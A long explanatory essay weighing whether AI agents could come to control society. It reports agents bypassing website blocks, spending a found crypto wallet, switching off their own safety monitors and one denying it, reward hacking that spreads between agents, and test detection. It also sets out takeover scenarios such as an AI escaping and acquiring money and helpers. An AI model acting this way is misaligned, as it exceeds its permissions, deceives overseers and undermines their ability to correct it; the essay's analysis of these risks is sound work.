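After the attack, OpenAI began publishing reports of other incidents. It had reported 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Both agents questioned in their reasoning whether this was ethical, then carried on. The second decided the money was "effectively abandoned".

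These agents understood the rule well enough to argue with it, so ignorance doesn't explain what they did. But each was trying to finish its assigned task, and neither is known to have gathered resources for later. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, attributes such behaviour to scoring programs that miss a cheat and reward it anyway, which makes the cheat more likely next time. OpenAI found something similar in its records. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and the training then reinforced it.

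On 20 October OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems the company uses to catch misbehaviour. One, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It interpreted this as covering safety alerts and switched them off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

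In the first case, the agent could easily have read a clumsy instruction too literally. The second is more worrying because of the denial. Agents do make false statements about their work by mistake, but forgetfulness is a less likely explanation here because both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*, OpenAI said the agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The company said that it had no satisfying explanation yet and was testing whether its models tend to look for excuses to avoid monitoring. A useful test would compare how often agents drop monitors when they copy code with how often they drop other parts that the task doesn't need. Carelessness alone couldn't explain a much higher rate for monitors.

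### How often agents cheat

A list of incidents can't show how common misconduct is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* noted that OpenAI gave this warning when it published an earlier group of reports. Giving many models the same opportunities to cheat provides better evidence.

The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI models cheat for a public tracker it launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate is a problem for an agent that works all day, because if it met 100 independent opportunities to cheat, it would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one. Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is very close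 to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

Measured rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, which is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that this was still the best result on CheatBench, where the runner-up cheated 39% of the time and the worst model 78%. Models differ widely on both tests, but neither test gives the rate a business could expect in its own work.

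### Cheating that spreads

Most such tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

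When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

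In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still went on to cheat. Vaid offers two explanations, neither of which involves a desire for power. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows a stuck agent a method that works. How a cheat was labeled made a large difference, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

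Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted a single cheat, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

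The experiments are limited because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But the pattern resembles what happened in July, when agents stuck on impossible tasks saw that others had found a way forward and joined them. Cheating also depends on the model. Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This probably isn't a permanent difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, because in another study Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

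### Whether more capable agents cheat less

On several measures, newer and stronger models behave better. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards of a public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra.

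Cheating probably fell recently because developers worked on the problem, not because models became more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable cheated five times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. In the training run that preceded the attack, complex cheating rose as the model learned. After July, OpenAI began to reward models more for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, which it had done too little before. Companies can therefore reduce cheating quickly when they try, but the next, more capable model won't necessarily cheat less.

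The low figures may also understate how often the models misbehave. The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra can often detect tests, which makes it hard to know whether a good result reflects how it behaves at other times. A score of zero does not rule out misbehaviour either, because a model that never misbehaves in 300 trials could still have a true rate of 1%. Astra had scored zero on OpenAI's test before the October case in which it removed its own monitor, although the test measured a different kind of misbehaviour.

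Harm can also rise while the rate of cheating falls. OpenAI says that most cheats are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, but that cheats have become more complex as models have improved. If a new model cheats a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as great.

### Harm from unreliable agents

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's researchers then had to use the same model to investigate it because there were too many long records to read themselves. Sol did this work poorly. It left a large amount of data out of one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records, and tended to accept the attacking agents' excuses. Readers may doubt that such a model could run an office, but hundreds of agents, a few dozen of them running on Sol, did break into a well-known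 technology company.

A break-in, like the search for a proof, can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. An agent that fails 99.9% of the time would still have a 95% chance of getting in at least once over 3,000 independent attempts. Sceptics, who tend to treat unreliability as a safety margin, overlook this, and so do people alarmed by the incidents, who tend to treat the damage as proof of general competence.

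Real attempts are less independent than that, and a well-secured system may have no way in. But agents that communicate can all use one agent's success. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the first way in, and hundreds were using it within hours. Even the best agents complete only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to IT Brew. That success rate is too low to keep freelance clients, but a similar rate could be more than enough for breaking into systems.

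Incompetence can also cause harm. Fortune (2026) reported that during the same period, OpenAI's agents requested one page of a Vanderbilt University news site tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a publicly readable log. Neither action had any apparent purpose.

Unreliability does help defenders when failed attempts are visible. If each attempt in the break-in example also had a 1% chance of alerting someone who could stop the agents, their chance of getting in before being caught would fall from 95% to about 9%. OpenAI had monitors that could raise such alerts but wasn't running them on the test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An agent that has to stay hidden can't make many mistakes, and the longer its scheme lasts, the more reliable it has to be. A single break-in is therefore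 much easier for today's agents than the long, undetected campaign that taking control of a society would probably require.

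## Whether greater intelligence brings control over society

To control a society, an AI system would need money, machines, and people who do what it asks, or substitutes for them. People who expect AI to dominate think enough intelligence would bring all of these. Critics say power depends mostly on things other than intelligence, such as legal authority and physical equipment, which people can withhold.

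### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. His argument starts from the intelligence explosion, because fast progress turns a short lead into a large gap. A company three months ahead of its closest rival would have systems about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every year, eight times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

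Bostrom thought a transition to superintelligence lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project ahead, while one lasting years would probably leave several. He listed six skills that could turn a lead into control: strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research, making money, and improving its own intelligence. A system with only some of these skills could use them to acquire the rest. A system that was good at hacking, for example, could steal the computing power it needed to improve itself. The result might be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

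The argument holds only if nobody copies, steals or shuts down the leading system while its lead is still small, and if progress is much faster than anyone has measured. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which is still far slower than capability doubling every week. The leading companies' public models remain similar in capability, though their unreleased models may differ more.

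The idea that greater intelligence brings control has nevertheless reached politics. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026, "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and derails regulation.

### Speed and copying

Training a new surgeon takes many years, but a company that has trained a good model can start another copy in the time it takes to load a file, and the copy has all the original's knowledge. AI can also read and write far faster than people. A group of copies that used these advantages well could outwork any human organisation, even if no copy were smarter than the organisation's best employee.

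The copies need chips and electricity, however, so someone has to pay for them. They also have to work together, and in the attack on Hugging Face, copies of the same model often got in one another's way. Amdahl's law limits the value of speed too, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a plan spends waiting for courts and builders.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what results, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose. They also argue that almost any such goals would be easier to achieve without people in the way. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with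 anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the AI would win. A beginner playing against the best chess program can safely predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make. Their book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which spreads outside the company that made it, obtains money and human helpers over the internet, and eventually releases an engineered disease that makes people more dependent on AI for treatments. They offer the story as an illustration and expect that the real method would be harder to foresee.

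The early steps are fairly plausible. OpenAI's agents have already spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet they found online, and people sometimes give AI money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on social media, though a human ran the account.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because both chess players start with the same pieces. Even the best program would lose to a competent player if it started with only a king and two pawns. People currently control nearly all of society's resources, including the power stations and the armies. The outcome would depend on how many of these an AI could take, or people would hand over, before anyone tried to stop it.

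The computing requirements have also changed. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the older scenario, which Yudkowsky did most to promote. In it, a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Today's leading models need enormous data centres, which a government can find and disconnect. But a superintelligence that emerged in one would start with far more computing power than the small team's system.

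The three arguments make different assumptions about resources:

| Argument | Money | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leader can turn its lead into wealth | Rivals don't copy or destroy the system in time | Few have to cooperate once the lead is large |
| Speed and copying | Someone keeps paying for the copies | Chips and electricity are plentiful | Human decisions don't hold up the work |
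| Yudkowsky and Soares | The AI can earn, steal or ask for it online | The AI can use other people's computers, then build its own | Some help, knowingly or not, until machines replace them |

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so for them the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable.

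Power over other people also depends on their consent. *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, whatever his abilities as a strategist. A more intelligent person without the office could not give the same orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely. They want to stop that capability from turning into power, using measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system only the access it needs. For example, a company might let an agent prepare payments but require a separate system to release the money. The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs its own analysis. This omission seriously limits the essay's use as an argument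 against AI dominance, since armies are one of the most direct ways to control a society.

### Slow adoption and physical bottlenecks

Technologies usually take a long time to change how people live. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so agents may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

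The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how large the physical part of a project can be. It had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about $74 million, or 4%. More than 80% went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, where factories produced the uranium and plutonium. If a superintelligence had done all the work of Los Alamos instantly and for free, the United States would have saved only 4% of the cost and would still have needed those factories.

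Spending is a poor measure of importance, though. Scientists also worked out the processes that the factories used, and better ideas might have made them much cheaper. Physicists' knowledge helped them start the project and get money for it, but didn't give them control of the weapon. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, which warned President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of other scientists signed a petition against using the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on published terms, but it never reached President Truman.

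### "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology"

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, and that cautious institutions such as hospitals are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Most had started using it without waiting for their hospitals to buy and approve a system.

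The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology well, so AI research wouldn't necessarily slow down even if ordinary businesses took decades to adopt AI. A superintelligence developed at these companies could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Alexander and colleagues admit that factories and robots are a bigger obstacle, but don't think it would last long.

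Alexander and colleagues also reject the idea that control measures will be enough. Ordinary computer security works because most attackers have limited skill and resources, but an organisation that faces a national intelligence agency has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. They think a superintelligent opponent would be more like the intelligence agency, so they want to prevent AI from becoming an opponent. They still value monitoring in the early stages, when AI is roughly as capable as people.

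### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this dispute is about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. Alexander and colleagues reply that size has no single scale either, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. They are right that a vague boundary doesn't make extreme cases meaningless. But their reply doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for talking about power, because a system could be far more intelligent than anyone and still lack the means to act.

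Narayanan and Kapoor also use "normal" more broadly than most readers would expect, since they count electricity as normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, then head of Apple. If a board of directors could still overrule the system, the two sides might disagree about whether people were in control or had handed the company over.

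The statistics on adoption can support either side. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the small share of hours. Alexander and colleagues say that hours can be misleading. They point to reports that officials may have used a chatbot to work out Trump's 2025 tariffs, which would mean that a single session affected world trade. The government denies the reports.

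The factual disagreements are about how long people will add something useful to an AI's work, and whether safeguards would hold against a system that tried to defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they expect this to become true of few real-world tasks. The AI Futures Project expects it to become true of most, after a period of recursive self-improvement. In 2025, it thought that period would begin within two to ten years.

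Since then the two sides have moved somewhat closer on how much AI could do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider the speed of AI research directly relevant to AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The first subject of their new research organisation is progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

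Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Enthusiasts tend to ignore the trials, and defenders of the status quo tend to end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues instead ask whether new methods and regulations could make testing faster. This is a more useful way to think about bottlenecks, but it also makes them less reassuring, because people who want AI's benefits will keep trying to remove the bottlenecks.

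### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many fields, skilled people already perform nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities matter because a system that could predict events and change minds far better than anyone else would need much less physical force to dominate society.

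AI is already more persuasive than the best humans researchers have tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policies in written conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic.

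| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The quality of individual arguments may therefore have a ceiling, but AI has still been more persuasive overall. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

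These results don't directly test the prediction, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and many people like giving to charity. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective. This is good evidence against a low ceiling on persuasion, although choosing a virtual fund is very different from betraying an employer or helping with a coup.

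AI persuasion works much less well when it has to be covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

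The two sets of results are compatible, because an open argument gets a person's full attention for several minutes while a covert one has to fit into conversations about other things. An AI could therefore win many arguments if people were willing to listen, but changing a society's opinions without anyone noticing would be harder. A shift of one point could still decide a close election if it changed votes as well as opinions.

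Warnings may offer some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policies in the study. But the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Most of these experiments have an AI argue for one side and nobody argue for the other. In a real campaign both sides would have an AI, and the effects might largely cancel out unless one side's AI was much better.

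### Forecasting

Every forecaster faces some uncertainty that skill can't remove. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 90%, someone who says 80% can expect a score of 0.10, while a perfect forecaster can expect 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit on geopolitical questions.

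The best AI forecasters have caught up with professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring round, but a year before that it was 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

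A tie between bots and professional forecasters doesn't show whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they are, the bots should stay roughly level with them, and if they aren't, the bots should soon pull ahead. Two close results in a row slightly favour a limit, but bots that were about to overtake the professionals would also have tied with them on the way. Alexander and colleagues concede that forecasting may have little room for improvement, but point out that earlier observers could have placed the limit at the level of television pundits, and then at that of the best individual forecasters, and would have been wrong both times.

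Even a firm limit on prediction wouldn't limit power by the same amount. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* compares the problem to pinball, in which nobody can predict the ball's path for long, but an expert does well by keeping the ball within reach of the flippers. Similarly, a government that can't predict the weather can still build flood defences.

### Numbers in place of brilliance

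Even if no single AI becomes intelligent enough to control society, many ordinary ones together might. Dario Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of AIs. In October 2026, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that larger groups of agents work faster but are only slightly more intelligent. He cited OpenAI's records, in which tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

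Economists often describe such diminishing returns with a power law, in which output grows as the number of workers raised to an exponent. Ord estimates an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. OpenAI's figures for tokens and experiments correspond to an exponent of about 0.1, though the agents also used tokens for a lot of other work.

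| Agents | Output at exponent 0.7 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times one agent | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 25 times | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 631 times | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 million | 15,849 times | 1,000 times | 4 times |

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support Naam's view. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said the use of many agents deserved less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. He credited the underlying model, and thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000.

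Other experiments found larger gains. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), using 16 copies of a small model instead of one raised its score on a web research test from 38.1% to 65.3%. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents running a small model into teams of ten and kept the best team's result. For the same money, this approach beat a leading model on six of 12 tasks. It needs a program that can score every attempt, so it is much less useful for work that is hard to check.

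The gains also shrink as groups grow. *Agensh* (2026) had agents reproduce complex software within six hours. On the one task with 1,024 agents, the score rose by about 2.4 points for each doubling from one agent to 128, but by only about 1.4 points for each doubling after that. Teams can also do worse than single agents. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which tested small models on customer service, teams scored 30.5 points lower on average, mostly because they used up their budgets before finishing. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of 260 setups in which coordination helped less as the individual agents got stronger.

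Naam is therefore probably right that a million copies of today's models wouldn't amount to a superintelligence. But much of gaining power doesn't require brilliant ideas. A million agents could hold separate conversations with a million voters, or read a million people's messages for a secret police force. Returns hardly diminish as agents are added to these jobs, because each job is independent of the others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already persuades people better than experts do because it produces more, so large numbers of agents may be more dangerous in politics than useful in research.

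### Handing over decisions gradually

In October 2026, in his introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith wondered how much the limits of agent swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily. In November, he asked whether an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. The question is a good one because people could lose control of society to AI that improves at an ordinary pace and never attempts a takeover.

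In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, these institutions can carry on without keeping people content. Voting and ownership would still give people some influence, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that weakening one protection will weaken others. A company that no longer depends on human workers, for example, can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many depend little on taxes and give their citizens little say.

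Suppose a city uses AI to assess applications for building permits. At first an official reads each file and sometimes disagrees. The AI is usually right, so the city gives the official 200 files a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The official still signs every permit but no longer makes most of the decisions. Nobody has chosen to give up control, and returning to the old system would mean hiring people for work they no longer know how to do.

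Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They say that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either the person will approve decisions without properly checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. They favour other kinds of oversight, and expect companies to keep control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That is reasonable while agents are as unreliable as they are now. But the incentive to keep control will weaken as agents become more reliable, which could make a gradual handover more likely.

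This route requires people to keep giving up authority for many years without successfully organising to take it back, even though they would start with the vote and legal ownership of the machines. It does not require a rogue AI or stolen money. Common Dreams reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang thinks avoiding such a handover will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

### People who use AI to take power

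People could also use obedient AI to dominate others. In an interview reported by Burg and Jekielek (2026) in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, Kokotajlo said that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country". He thinks that even if a company kept its systems under control, a tiny group would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history. He wants governments to make the largest companies slow down their work on self-improving AI and put more resources into customers and medical research.

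AI systems wouldn't have to be superintelligent to help someone seize power. Anyone who seizes power needs thousands of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and two colleagues warned that leaders might replace the people they rely on with AI loyal only to the leaders, or that developers might secretly train a widely used system to serve one person.

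Software could replace censors and clerks before it could replace soldiers, because replacing soldiers would require large numbers of reliable robots or autonomous weapons. A president or general who commanded an army would face a smaller obstacle than an AI starting from nothing, because they would already have the money, the machines and at least some of the people needed.

Making AI obedient wouldn't prevent this, and could make it easier. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse illegal orders, as the KGB unit refused to attack the parliament. But whoever controls the training could remove those refusals, so outsiders would need a way to inspect what the systems had learned.

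## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Most of the evidence in this dispute fits both views. On the superintelligence view, AI is heading quickly for superintelligence; on the sceptical view, progress will be slower, more uneven or less decisive. People on both sides would expect agents to improve quickly, fail at odd moments and sometimes cheat, so seeing agents do these things gives them little reason to switch views.

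### Comparing likelihoods

An observation favours a view to the extent that it was more likely on that view than on the alternative. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, turns this into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on view A / chance of it on view B)

Suppose someone gives the superintelligence view a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). They then learn of something that had a 60% chance of happening if that view was right and a 50% chance if the sceptical view was right. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 1.2, and multiplying the odds by this raises them to 0.3, a probability of about 23%. If the first chance was still 60% but the second was only 10%, the odds would be multiplied by 6 and rise to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

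An event that is unlikely on both views can still favour one of them. If it had a 4% chance on one view and a 1% chance on the other, the likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise the same person's confidence in the first view from 20% to 50%.

Weak evidence can add up if the observations are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6.2. Ten benchmark scores from one new model mostly reflect the same improvement, so together they provide little more evidence than one score would.

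### Blunders and famous successes

Suppose the chance that at least one leading agent makes an absurd mistake this month is 95% if the superintelligence view is true and 99% if the sceptical view is true. Someone who gave the superintelligence view a 20% chance would lower that only to 19.3% after seeing such a mistake. Mistakes posted online are even weaker evidence, because people choose which ones to post. If users give agents ten million tasks a day and one in a million produces an absurd mistake, there will be ten new examples every day, whichever view is true.

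A famous success can be strong evidence against one kind of scepticism about AI and weak evidence against another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI had a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if the superintelligence view was right. A sceptic who thought that language models only strung words together might have put the chance at 0.1%. A proof would then be 100 times as likely on the superintelligence view as on the sceptic's, which is enough to raise the probability of the superintelligence view from 20% to 96%. A sceptic who expected AI to excel wherever a program can check the answer might have said 8%, and compared with that view, a proof would raise the probability only from 20% to 24%.

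### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from both camps, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had drafted after talking to each group.

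The signatories thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if agents still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. So by their own account, a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score or a failed flight booking would not distinguish between their views.

They did agree on one decisive test. If developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. By strong AGI they meant systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. But the result would arrive too late to help anyone prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor offered an earlier sign, writing that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

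Another test is how long basic unreliability lasts. *AI 2027* predicted that developers could plausibly fix it within five years and probably would within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. They also predicted that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two groups said they were working together on measures that would distinguish their predicted futures sooner.

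One prediction shared by both camps already looks too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet about a year after the statement, AI had helped to solve two Millennium problems. People directed both efforts, so the prediction may still hold, since it concerns only independent discovery. Because both camps made the prediction, its failure would suggest that progress has been fast but would not show which camp is right.

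### Observations that would discriminate

The most useful observations are those that one side would find hard to explain. The table lists at least one such observation for each of the five premises in the argument from today's agents to dominance.

| Premise | Observation | Superintelligence view | Sceptical view | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep improving | Time horizon at 99% success | Grows about as fast as the 50% horizon | Falls further and further behind it | METR, with many more short tasks |
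| Present limits disappear | Success on randomly chosen real tasks, without intervention | Nears that of competent staff within a few years | Rises mainly where work is easy to check | Employers, with outside auditors |
| AI speeds up AI research | Share of a new model's improvement that came from AI's ideas | Grows from very little to most of it | Stays small; AI mainly carries out people's ideas | AI companies and resident evaluators |
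| AI speeds up AI research | Growth in capability at fixed computing power | Each gain takes less time than the last | Gains slow as ideas get harder to find | AI companies |
| Agents act against people's wishes | Concealed misconduct after developers fix faulty tasks and restrict access | Persists, and grows more sophisticated in stronger models | Falls like other software faults | Auditors with access to internal records |
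| Capability brings control | Important decisions that people no longer really make | Spread through companies, governments and armies | Remain rare; people keep catching errors | Regulators and public auditors |

The first test will take time. If the 99% horizon of 19 seconds calculated for Claude Opus 4.6 were accurate, and the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach an hour in late 2028. Measuring a success rate near 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent runs at each task length. METR's 228 tasks, with six runs each, provide only 1,368 runs for all lengths combined. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, since an agent can't score 99% if one task in fifty is broken.

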